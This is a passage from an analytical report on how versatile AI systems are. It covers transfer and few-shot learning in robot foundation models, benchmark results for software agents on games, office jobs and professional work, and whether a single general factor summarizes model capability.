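Robots can also learn from data on human movement. *EWAM* (2026) compares two policies with the same design and the same robot data, only one of which had first trained on human data. On 50 simulated tasks with a robot body that was new to both policies, the best success rate was 66.9% with human data and 40.1% without it. Developers have good reason to want this transfer, because recording people at work is much cheaper than teleoperating robots.

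### New appliances, with and without coaching

In its announcement of the model *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given only that request, the robot made a few false starts, did part of the job and never finished. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

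After several coached attempts, Ai and colleagues used the recorded instructions to train the model that chooses the steps. The robot could then do the task on its own about as well as it had with a coach. They did this for five tasks. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot, so adapting it took only some spoken coaching and a round of fine-tuning.

It is hard to say how new the task was. After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket, and some related ones in a public dataset. The backbone had probably also processed text and images of air fryers. Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may be "remixing" old skills, but argue that this hardly matters to a user, who gets the task done either way. That seems right for the user, but it matters more for forecasting, because recombination can only cover tasks whose component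 movements are already in the data.

Success rates are often above 90% on tasks from the training data, compared with 60% to 80% on new tasks and new pairings of task and robot. Most of the new tasks would therefore count as covered if the threshold were a 50% success rate, but almost none would if it were 90%.

### Variety and quantity

Ai and colleagues also tested whether the variety of the training tasks mattered, separately from the amount of data. They trained one model without the most varied 20% of their robot data and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount. On short tasks that neither model had practised, such as scooping rice into a cooker, the model without the most varied data did much worse than both the other model and one trained on all the data.

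This is close to what Maurer and colleagues' theory predicts for new tasks. Another possible explanation is that the most varied fifth of the data also contained the recordings most similar to the test tasks, so the model lost relevant training data as well as variety. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such large datasets are very difficult to divide cleanly.

### When joint training hurts

Other teams have found that pooling data can make robots perform worse. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), researchers combined five sources of robot data in one model. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average success rate on real robots fell by 10.8 percentage points, which they attribute to conflicts between data from different robot bodies.

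The researchers then gave less weight to ambiguous and low-quality samples. With this change, the pooled model beat conventionally fine-tuned specialists on 7 of 12 tasks and tied with them on 4. So the data from other robots contained useful information, but the standard training method could not extract it.

*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) helps explain when the damage occurs. It trained one policy on recordings from many legged robots. Four-legged robots, which supplied most of the data, seemed to benefit. Two-legged robots had few similar bodies to learn from, and two of them, the Unitree H1 and G1, did much worse than when they trained alone. They did worse only when the data combined many kinds of robot with a large share of poor attempts. When most recordings were from experts, the pooled model learned as well as separate ones.

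This pattern resembles Hanneke and Kpotufe's theoretical result that simple pooling works well when noise is low. It also fits the laundry experiment, where poor recordings did harm only when they weren't labelled by quality. Better labelling could therefore remove some negative transfer, though it would not help when two robots need incompatible movements for the same job.

Averages can also hide losses on particular tasks. *Dream4ACT* (2026) examines 31 simulated tasks on one type of robot. In the original results, joint and single-robot training differed by more than 15 percentage points on six of them. The researchers trained a new model on the same tasks using only that robot, and the comparison suggested interference on specific tasks. A factory that needed one of those six tasks would have reason to prefer the single-robot model, even if the joint model did better on average.

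### From an hour of data to one demonstration

Successive models from the company Generalist have become easier to adapt. Generalist trains them mainly on recordings of people wearing inexpensive devices as they work in places such as homes and factories. By April 2026, when it announced GEN-1, it had collected more than half a million hours of these recordings. Before fine-tuning, GEN-1 had been trained on no robot data.

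Generalist gave GEN-1 about an hour of robot data for each of several selected tasks. On servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, it reached 99% success. An earlier model, GEN-0, averaged 64% on the same three tasks, and a version of GEN-0 with no prior broad training averaged 19%. The difference was largest for the vacuum cleaners, where that version succeeded 2% of the time.

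The rise from 19% to 64% is clearer evidence for transfer than the later rise to 99%, because it compares the same design with and without broad training. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, Generalist added data and computing power, used reinforcement learning, and changed how the model runs on the robot. Any of these changes could have contributed to the final 35 points. The company says that not every task it tried reached 99%.

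In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that needs only one demonstration of a task before attempting it. A person records a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, often with a pair of handheld grippers, and places it in the model's 30-second memory. The robot attempts the task immediately, with no change to the model's weights. Across ten short tasks, including unzipping a pouch and taking the lid off a jar, the average success rate was 59%.

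Fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised this to 83%. It took ten training steps, each one small adjustment to the weights, whereas earlier robot models often needed tens of thousands. On one held-out task, the model reached 66.5% after a single step on one minute of data. Ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, so Generalist thinks fine-tuning mostly rearranges knowledge the model already has.

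| Model | What each new task required | Tasks tested | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 design, no broad training | About an hour of robot data | Three selected tasks | 19% |
| GEN-0 (November 2025) | About an hour of robot data | The same three | 64% |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | About an hour of robot data | The same three | 99% |
| GEN-1.5 (August 2026) | Five minutes of data and ten training steps | Ten short tasks | 83% |
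| GEN-1.5 (August 2026) | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | The same ten | 59% |

The first three rows show reliability improving with the same amount of time. The last two use much less time but cover different and generally simpler tasks, so they do not extend the same curve. GEN-1.5 was less reliable after five minutes than GEN-1 was after an hour in April, failing on 17% of attempts compared with about 1%. Generalist does not say how many attempts the GEN-1.5 averages are based on.

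As $a$, the cost of adding a task, has fallen, $F$ has risen. Generalist had been training GEN-1.5 continuously for more than eight months when it announced these results.

### The cost of reliability

A rival company, Skild AI, released its own model of this kind, S1, in the same month. *Introducing S1* compares two versions that the company trained on the same data, with the same amount of computing and nearly the same design. One took its instructions as text and the other as a video of someone doing the task. With 1,000 hours of training data, the text version did better on familiar tasks, by 53% to 43%. With 100,000 hours, the video version reached 66% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for the text version.

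These figures are success rates for single steps, and a person intervened after failures so the robot could attempt the next step. If each step succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would complete ten steps in a row without help less than 2% of the time. Skild AI shows S1 potting a plant and cooking pancakes in runs of up to ten minutes, but an average of 66% per step suggests such runs often fail without help.

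Skild AI also found that the text version needed about 380 demonstrations to match what the video version did with one. With 2,000 demonstrations, the text version overtook it and reached 86%. So a robot can now attempt a new task with very little data, which might be enough for a home user, but the high reliability that factories usually need still takes a lot of data.

When a task has plenty of data, broad training may not raise final performance. Skild AI cites a 2026 study by Oh and colleagues in which policies trained from scratch matched the peak performance of fine-tuned foundation models once there was enough data for the task. The company concludes that the main purpose of broad training is to let robots learn quickly.

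### Results from other groups and customers

Several groups have now taught robots new tasks from one example. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) reviews results from the companies Rhoda, Ant Group, Generalist and Skild AI. It also describes an academic project in which Edward Johns and his team taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day, with one demonstration per task. Paxton considers it settled that robots can learn general manipulation tasks in this way and that the method improves with scale.

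Because these groups used their own models, robots and tasks, their agreement makes the general finding much more credible, but it does not confirm specific numbers such as GEN-1.5's 59%. They disagree about what leads to in-context learning. Generalist reports that the ability appeared without any training designed to produce it. Paxton thinks developers often have to train robot models for it specifically, as Skild AI did. If Generalist is right, other developers may get the same ability just by collecting more data.

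Outside companies have also begun to adapt these models to their own work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a service that lets customers upload demonstrations and fine-tune the company's models. One customer, Almond, wanted its robot to smooth the rough edges of parts used to build the robot. It had a working model after four days of collecting data, training, testing and using the failures to decide what to record next. Another company, Actor, worked with Physical Intelligence on an unoccupied wheel loader that fills dump trucks.

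Four days is probably a more realistic measure of the effort adaptation takes than five minutes of data, because it includes the work between training runs. It is still short compared with a conventional engineering project. Customers chose these jobs, which removes one weakness of the laboratory tests, but Physical Intelligence chose which customers to feature and gives no success rates for their robots.

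## Tests of software models across many kinds of work

Developers usually choose the tasks on which they report their own models' results. Public tests, or benchmarks, give developers less control because other people write the tasks and often keep some of them secret. On benchmarks for computer work, the best general-purpose language models now make at least some progress on almost every kind of task, but the share of tasks they finish ranges from nearly all on some benchmarks to less than half on others.

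### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles, a set of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The earlier puzzles come with solved examples, but in these games players aren't told even the goal, and they learn the rules only by trying actions and watching what changes. The designers leave out words, numbers and cultural symbols and avoid any likeness to existing games, so knowledge from the internet should be of little use.

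The score depends on efficiency as well as completion. If the median person who finishes a level needs $h$ actions and the AI needs $a$, the AI scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap on the extra credit for beating people. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. But in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%.

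In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on a private set of games, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. *Results* does not name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the 99.9% score.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model reasons before it acts.

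| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns show the same model. The adapter mostly gives it better memory and contains no strategy for the games. With the adapter, Astra does almost equally well at every level of effort.

Astra needed the memory, but it was also a much better player than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of memory, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to only 38.3%, although those games are easier than the private ones. TNW's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role. TNW is right, however, that the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% uses scores from different harnesses.

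Other harnesses do contain strategies. A team at Duke University built one while working on three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game outside those three but left it at 0% on another. A harness like this gives the model some of its engineers' understanding, but it helps only where their strategy fits. The Provider Adapter worked across the whole private set, so Astra's versatility seems to come from the model together with a general-purpose memory.

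With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Since each action gives the player some experience of the game, Astra is efficient in roughly Chollet's sense. But it still costs much more than human players. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

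### Long jobs on a computer

The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and a definite end, and nothing changes unless the player acts. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is closer to office work. It has 108 jobs on a real computer desktop, with working copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. In one job, the AI must submit an expense claim, which requires it to read the company's policy, match receipts to bank records and find the employee's details in an old report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain.

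When *OSWorld* introduced the first version of its benchmark, people could do about 72% of the tasks and the best model could do 12%. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version. The original tasks took about two minutes each, while the benchmark's newer jobs take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

The new jobs have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, and the strict score is the share of jobs in which the AI passed every checkpoint. The tracking site Steel.dev collects both scores.

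| Model | Who ran the test | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6%, but no strict score, on the jobs that work without internet access. Each job took roughly 40 minutes. These runs differ in their tasks and settings, so small gaps between models mean little.

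The gap between the two scores is much larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the strict score in its charts. That score is the better guide to whether someone can hand over a job without checking the result, since an expense claim with even one wrong figure may be sent back. The partial score is more relevant to a user who plans to check and finish the work, although finding a missing step can take longer than doing it.

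In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. XLANG Lab found that the agents could generally operate the software and write code, but failed because they forgot a requirement, missed a message that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check the result. They spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from and fixing mistakes.

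These weaknesses matter in almost any long job, from processing insurance forms to editing video, so fixing them could raise scores on many kinds of work at once. That makes the outlook for versatility better than it would be if models lacked many separate skills.

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests models on business operations. Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) describes its tasks as simulated office work with many steps across several applications. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 31.4%, Claude Opus 5 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1%. OpenAI gives no human score. Astra more than doubled the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still fails most of these tasks, even though it plays unfamiliar games almost perfectly.

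### Professional work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests AI models on finished pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, from 44 occupations. According to gentic.news, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's first results, experts rated the best model's work as good as the professional's or better in just under half of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

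OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October article in EconoTimes (2026). The software company Vellum lists more recent scores from a variant called GDPval-AA v2, with 1,853 points for Claude Fable 5.1, 1,824 for Claude Opus 5 and 1,711 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These points rank the models but do not measure how often an expert would prefer a model's work to a professional's.

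The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects include architecture, animation and game development, and each took professionals about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's. The best agent at the time, Manus, reached that standard on 2.5% of projects.

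That figure is now too old to describe current models, but it is still worth comparing with the GDPval result from a month earlier, because the two tests gave such different impressions of AI systems from the same period. Both were meant to measure economically valuable work. GDPval tasks had a clear brief and required one piece of work, while many of the freelance projects required several files in unusual formats that had to fit together.

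A more recent test, Agents' Last Exam, covers a similarly wide range. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), agents use real software to carry out more than 1,000 tasks, which come from experts in 55 professional subfields. OpenAI reports scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Does one number summarize a model?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI models. The example below uses OpenAI's figures for five models on three tests, covering office operations, coding and research-level mathematics.

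| Model | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 57.9% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 55.8% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 52.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 37.3% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% | 44.5% | 87.8% |

The calculation starts by putting the tests on the same scale. For each test, subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, so that every test has a variance of 1. Then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which runs from −1 to 1. In the order of the columns above, the correlation matrix is

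$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.89&0.53\\0.89&1&0.32\\0.53&0.32&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The next step is to combine the three rescaled scores into one weighted sum that separates the models as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Here its weights are 0.65, 0.61 and 0.45, and its variance, which is the largest eigenvalue of $R$, is 2.19. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for

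$$\frac{\lambda_1}{3}=\frac{2.19}{3}\approx 73\%$$

of the variation. Three completely unrelated tests would give 33%.

Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the result depends heavily on which models and tests are included. Replacing the mathematics test with a second coding test, DeepSWE, lowers the share to 64%, because scores on the two coding tests are almost uncorrelated among these five models (about −0.04). Adding an imaginary sixth model that scores zero on all three original tests raises the share from 73% to 93%, because most of the variation is then between that model and the other five.

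Published estimates from larger samples have the same weakness, since they include many small models. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, David Ilić (2023) analyzed two sets of results, the larger with 1,232 models, and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted the results better than one. The models in both studies are now obsolete. It seems safe to conclude that a single score distinguishes weak models from strong ones very well, but we can be less sure that it distinguishes the best models from each other.

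Epoch AI's capabilities index puts this idea to practical use. Not every model takes every test, so a simple average would favour models that took easy ones. Epoch AI instead gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and fits

$$\text{score}_{m,b}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

to all the available results. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests together. It also has to leave out anything that one number cannot capture. In 2025, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found a second pattern, in which Claude models were better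 at working as agents than their general level suggested, and worse at vision and mathematics.

### Why a common factor does not prove one ability

Among children aged 4 to 14, height, vocabulary and running speed rise together because all three tend to increase with age. The first component would account for much of the variation, but that would not show that a single ability produces all three. In AI, computing power, training data and the developer's budget may play the same role as age. A rich laboratory can improve its model's coding, mathematics and office skills in the same year by paying for separate training in each.

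There is also a statistical explanation. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even when people have many small, independent abilities, as long as each test draws on a large number of them. Two tests then correlate because they draw on some of the same abilities.

Factor analysis also misses any ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so the test contributes nothing to the first component. One factor could therefore account for 95% of the variation among models even if they all have the same serious gap.

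The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If broad training produces a shared ability, that ability should help with tasks that no developer has prepared for. If the correlation comes from developers paying for many kinds of training at once, scores can keep rising together on the tasks that training covers while scores on other tasks lag.

### Uneven abilities

*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a total score of 57% and GPT-4, a model from 2023, 27%. Both models' marks were very uneven across the ten abilities that make up the total.

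| Ability, out of 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Between the two models, mathematics improved by 6 marks and reasoning by 7, while three abilities did not improve. A single index would have shown a large general gain.

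More recent results suggest that some of these marks would now be higher. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence of better reasoning on new problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of finding repeated details in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and 96.3% on texts up to twice that length. These scores suggest better working memory.

Storing long-term memories is harder to judge. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, Astra can keep notes during long sessions and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as ways around a missing ability, because the model itself has learned nothing. Burnell and colleagues say testers should judge the whole system, so the notes would count under their rule. A customer may not care which view is right if the notes work, but searching a growing collection of notes may be a poor substitute for what an employee learns in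 a year.

Two models can score almost the same on one test and very differently on a closely related one. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 set of puzzles. On its successor, ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%.

A model can also succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another. In SRE-Bench, models must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Most of its single-attempt failures were therefore on tasks it could solve, but not every time. The lower figure is the relevant one for anyone who runs a job only once and has no way to check the result.

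### Familiar questions and easy grading

A high score is weaker evidence of versatility if the model has trained on similar questions. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on older ARC puzzles, the prompt represented colours only as numbers and did not say which number meant which colour. The model's reasoning still identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC puzzles do. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. Keeping the test puzzles secret does not solve this, because a developer can generate millions of similar ones, check the answers automatically and train on the successful attempts.

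Newer questions help show how much models benefit from having seen test material in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen these flaws in training, so it built another version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so familiarity probably explains only part of the drop.

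ARC-AGI-3 protects better than the older puzzles against training for the test, because its private games are deliberately different from the public ones. Developers could still have trained their models on other invented games, which would make the results weaker evidence of learning from scratch. That training would matter less to users if the skill carried over to real software.

The need to grade answers also affects which tasks a test includes. For OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab tightened the instructions or dropped the task when it could not define the range of acceptable answers. Only 11.5% of the total score comes from AI graders, and the rest comes from automatic checks. These choices make the scores more trustworthy but exclude work that consists mostly of deciding what counts as a good result.

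Developers also favour tasks with answers that a program can check, because reinforcement learning works best on them. Tests and training therefore tend to favour the same tasks, and average scores probably overstate how well models do on other tasks. ARC Prize argues that current models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on their answers. In *R&D World*, Buntz (2026) describes an experiment with less exact feedback, in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to do research on their own. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers.

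## Tests of dedicated robot models across many tasks

Few public benchmarks test many dedicated robot models on the same tasks, because each test needs a robot, a room and someone to put the objects back after every attempt, while language models can be compared with little more than a shared set of questions. Success rates on these robot benchmarks are much lower than the ones companies report.

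### Why robot models are hard to compare

Results can change with the lighting, the camera position, the table surface or how precisely someone resets the scene, as Chen, Chen and colleagues point out in *RoboDojo* (2026). Two laboratories could therefore get different success rates for the same policy on the same task.

Simulation removes most of these differences, but in *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) criticize older simulated benchmarks such as LIBERO for using nearly identical scenes in training and testing. Policies soon reach very high scores on such tests, but these scores don't show how the policies would cope with a new scene.

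Test results also depend a lot on chance when a robot makes few attempts. If a robot succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. The chip company NVIDIA calculates that 1,030 attempts narrow this range to between 88.0% and 91.8% for a policy that succeeds about 90% of the time. It adds that most published benchmarks use too few attempts to tell two policies apart.

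Researchers can collect more attempts by sharing the work. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which volunteers at different laboratories compare pairs of policies on real robots. According to itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered as evaluators but often did not complete all their assigned comparisons. RoboArena now marks policies that have too few comparisons for a reliable rank.

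### How RoboDojo works

RoboDojo, which a group of universities released in July 2026, has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real-world tasks, all for two-armed robots. A non-profit foundation runs its leaderboard, and no company takes part in the official testing.

The simulated tasks test five abilities. In the 12 generalization tasks, half of the attempts use a familiar scene, and the other half change the background, lighting and objects and add as many as 25 distracting items. The eight precision tasks include pushing tubes into narrow holes. Eight tasks require long sequences, such as sorting several objects into separate places, sometimes by passing them from one arm to the other. In one of the six memory tasks, a conveyor belt carries an object out of sight, and the robot must later pick out a matching one. The last eight tasks have open instructions, for which the training data includes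 the necessary skills but not the goals. For example, a robot that has often grasped things in other tasks must pick up whatever the instruction names.

Chen and colleagues supply 100 demonstrations for each real task and for each of the 34 simulated tasks outside the open group. The real demonstrations total 17.9 hours, or about an hour per task.

The overall success rate is the average of the five dimensions:

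$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i\in d}s_i$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of tasks in dimension $d$, and $s_i$ is the success rate on task $i$. Each memory task therefore has a weight of 1/30, twice that of a generalization task. RoboDojo also reports a score out of 100 that gives credit for unfinished attempts.

Chen and colleagues trained three copies of most policies and gave each copy 50 attempts at every simulated task. On the real robots, each policy had 10 attempts per task, or 180 in total. Before each attempt, an evaluator arranged the objects to match a transparent image of the required layout overlaid on the live camera picture. Three people then scored each recording under a double-blind protocol. When the researchers repeated the full real-robot test three times with three of the policies, the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most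 1.3 percentage points, although results on individual tasks varied much more.

Expert teleoperators did the same tasks under the same limits to provide a human baseline. Those who worked in simulation each had over 1,000 hours of practice and had helped create the training data, so they set a higher standard than an ordinary person would.

### The July results

Of the 30 policies in the July simulation results, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA did best, with an average success rate of 8.8%. The teleoperators averaged 76.0%.

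| Dimension | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | Best result by any policy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 8.4% | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8.0% | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences | 14.9% | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 12.1% | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open instructions | 0.6% | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Average | 8.8% | 8.8% | 76.0% |

The policies almost always failed on open instructions, the tasks closest to what people usually mean by a versatile robot. People did better on these tasks than on those testing precision, long sequences or memory, so the tasks were not unusually hard to carry out. Chen and colleagues think the policies can often recognize objects and understand language but fail to turn an unfamiliar instruction into the right movements.

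The generalization average does not show how steeply scores dropped from familiar to altered scenes. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 22.0 out of 100, with partial credit, in familiar scenes but only 1.6 in altered ones. Spatial Forcing, a policy with training meant to improve its sense of three-dimensional space, fell less, from 21.3 to 7.0.

In precision tasks, many policies did not seem to check whether one step had succeeded before starting the next. For instance, after failing to line up a key, they often made the insertion movement anyway, whereas a person would notice the error and try again.

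The best of the ten policies tested on the real robots was Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. It succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, while the teleoperators succeeded every time. Of its 23 successes, 11 came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles. By the coverage formula, π0.5 covered 2 of the 18 tasks (11%) at a 50% success threshold and none at 90%.

Results in simulation only roughly predicted results on real robots. InternVLA-A1 came 17th in simulation, with a success rate of 1.1%, but second on the real robots, with 7.2%. The real tasks are not copies of the simulated ones, so the rankings may differ because of the tasks as much as because of the simulator.

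### The leaderboard since July

Developers have raised the simulation record quickly. The table lists dedicated robot models that have led the board.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Type | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | VLA | 8.8% |
| 24 August | DM0.5 | VLA | 19.3% |
| 9 October | VPP2 | WAM | 32.3% |
| 1 December | WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview | WAM | 36.1% |

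Dexmal's *DM05-MEM-Robodojo-Sim* breaks down the August result. DM0.5 succeeded on 47.4% of memory attempts, compared with 12.1% for the July leader. Memory accounts for about 7 points of the 10.5-point rise in the overall average. This version of DM0.5 receives up to 20 earlier camera images, one per second, which probably explains much of the gain. It still succeeded on only 2.1% of open-instruction attempts.

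The later gains must have been broader. WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview, from the Chinese company Manifold AI, succeeded on 62.2% of attempts at memory tasks, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). Its overall average was 36.05%, so the other four dimensions must have averaged about 29.5%. The same calculation gives 12.3% for DM0.5 and 8.0% for the July leader.

Some of the improvement since July may come from better preparation for this particular test. Chen and colleagues trained all 30 July policies themselves, whereas the later leaders came from companies that had a strong incentive to tune one model carefully. More training data was apparently not essential. VPP2 used only the standard dataset, according to *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首* (高, 2026), and still reached more than three times the July record. Developers could also overfit to the public test layouts, but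 the organizers check official submissions on hidden ones.

In late September the top entry came from Simate, which used an automated research system and human engineers to improve its model, according to Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026). This entry is hard to place in the table because it is unclear whether it was a dedicated robot model running alone. VPP2 and WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview are clearer cases. Both are WAMs, and 环球网 reports that the WorldScape model led without help from an agent.

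RoboDojo has a separate track for agents, which can plan, call tools and use other models. 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reports that Manifold AI's agent had reached 39.4% on this track by 19 October. The agent can call a WorldScape robot policy as one of its skills, so its score reflects a combination of agent and robot policy.

In July the best WAM trailed four VLAs on the board. WAMs have since replaced VLAs at the top, which may mean that predicting future images helps a robot choose its movements. Manifold AI reports that its own WAM succeeded on 66% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 28% for a VLA. But that WAM was also built to learn from a human demonstration in its input, so the comparison does not show which feature made the difference.

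### One model, different scores

NVIDIA's RoboLab takes nearly the opposite approach to RoboDojo's. Its 120 simulated tasks all involve picking things up and placing them. Yang and colleagues tested policies trained only on recordings from real robots. The instructions test whether a policy can, for example, count objects, recognize colours or interpret "and" and "or".

On NVIDIA's leaderboard in early December, the best dedicated robot model was Lakeside, at 51.0%, followed by the VLA BiMind v0.5 at 49.2% and the WAM Praxis-1 at 46.2%. The agent AMP1 scored much higher, at 86.0%. The older π0.5, a convenient model to compare across tests, scored 28.0%.

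| Test | Training for the test | π0.5 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, 120 pick-and-place tasks | None in the simulator | 28.0% |
| RoboDojo, 18 real tasks | 100 demonstrations per task | 12.8% |
| RoboDojo, 42 simulated tasks | 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks | 6.9% |
| RoboDojo, the 8 open tasks alone | None for these tasks | 1.7% |

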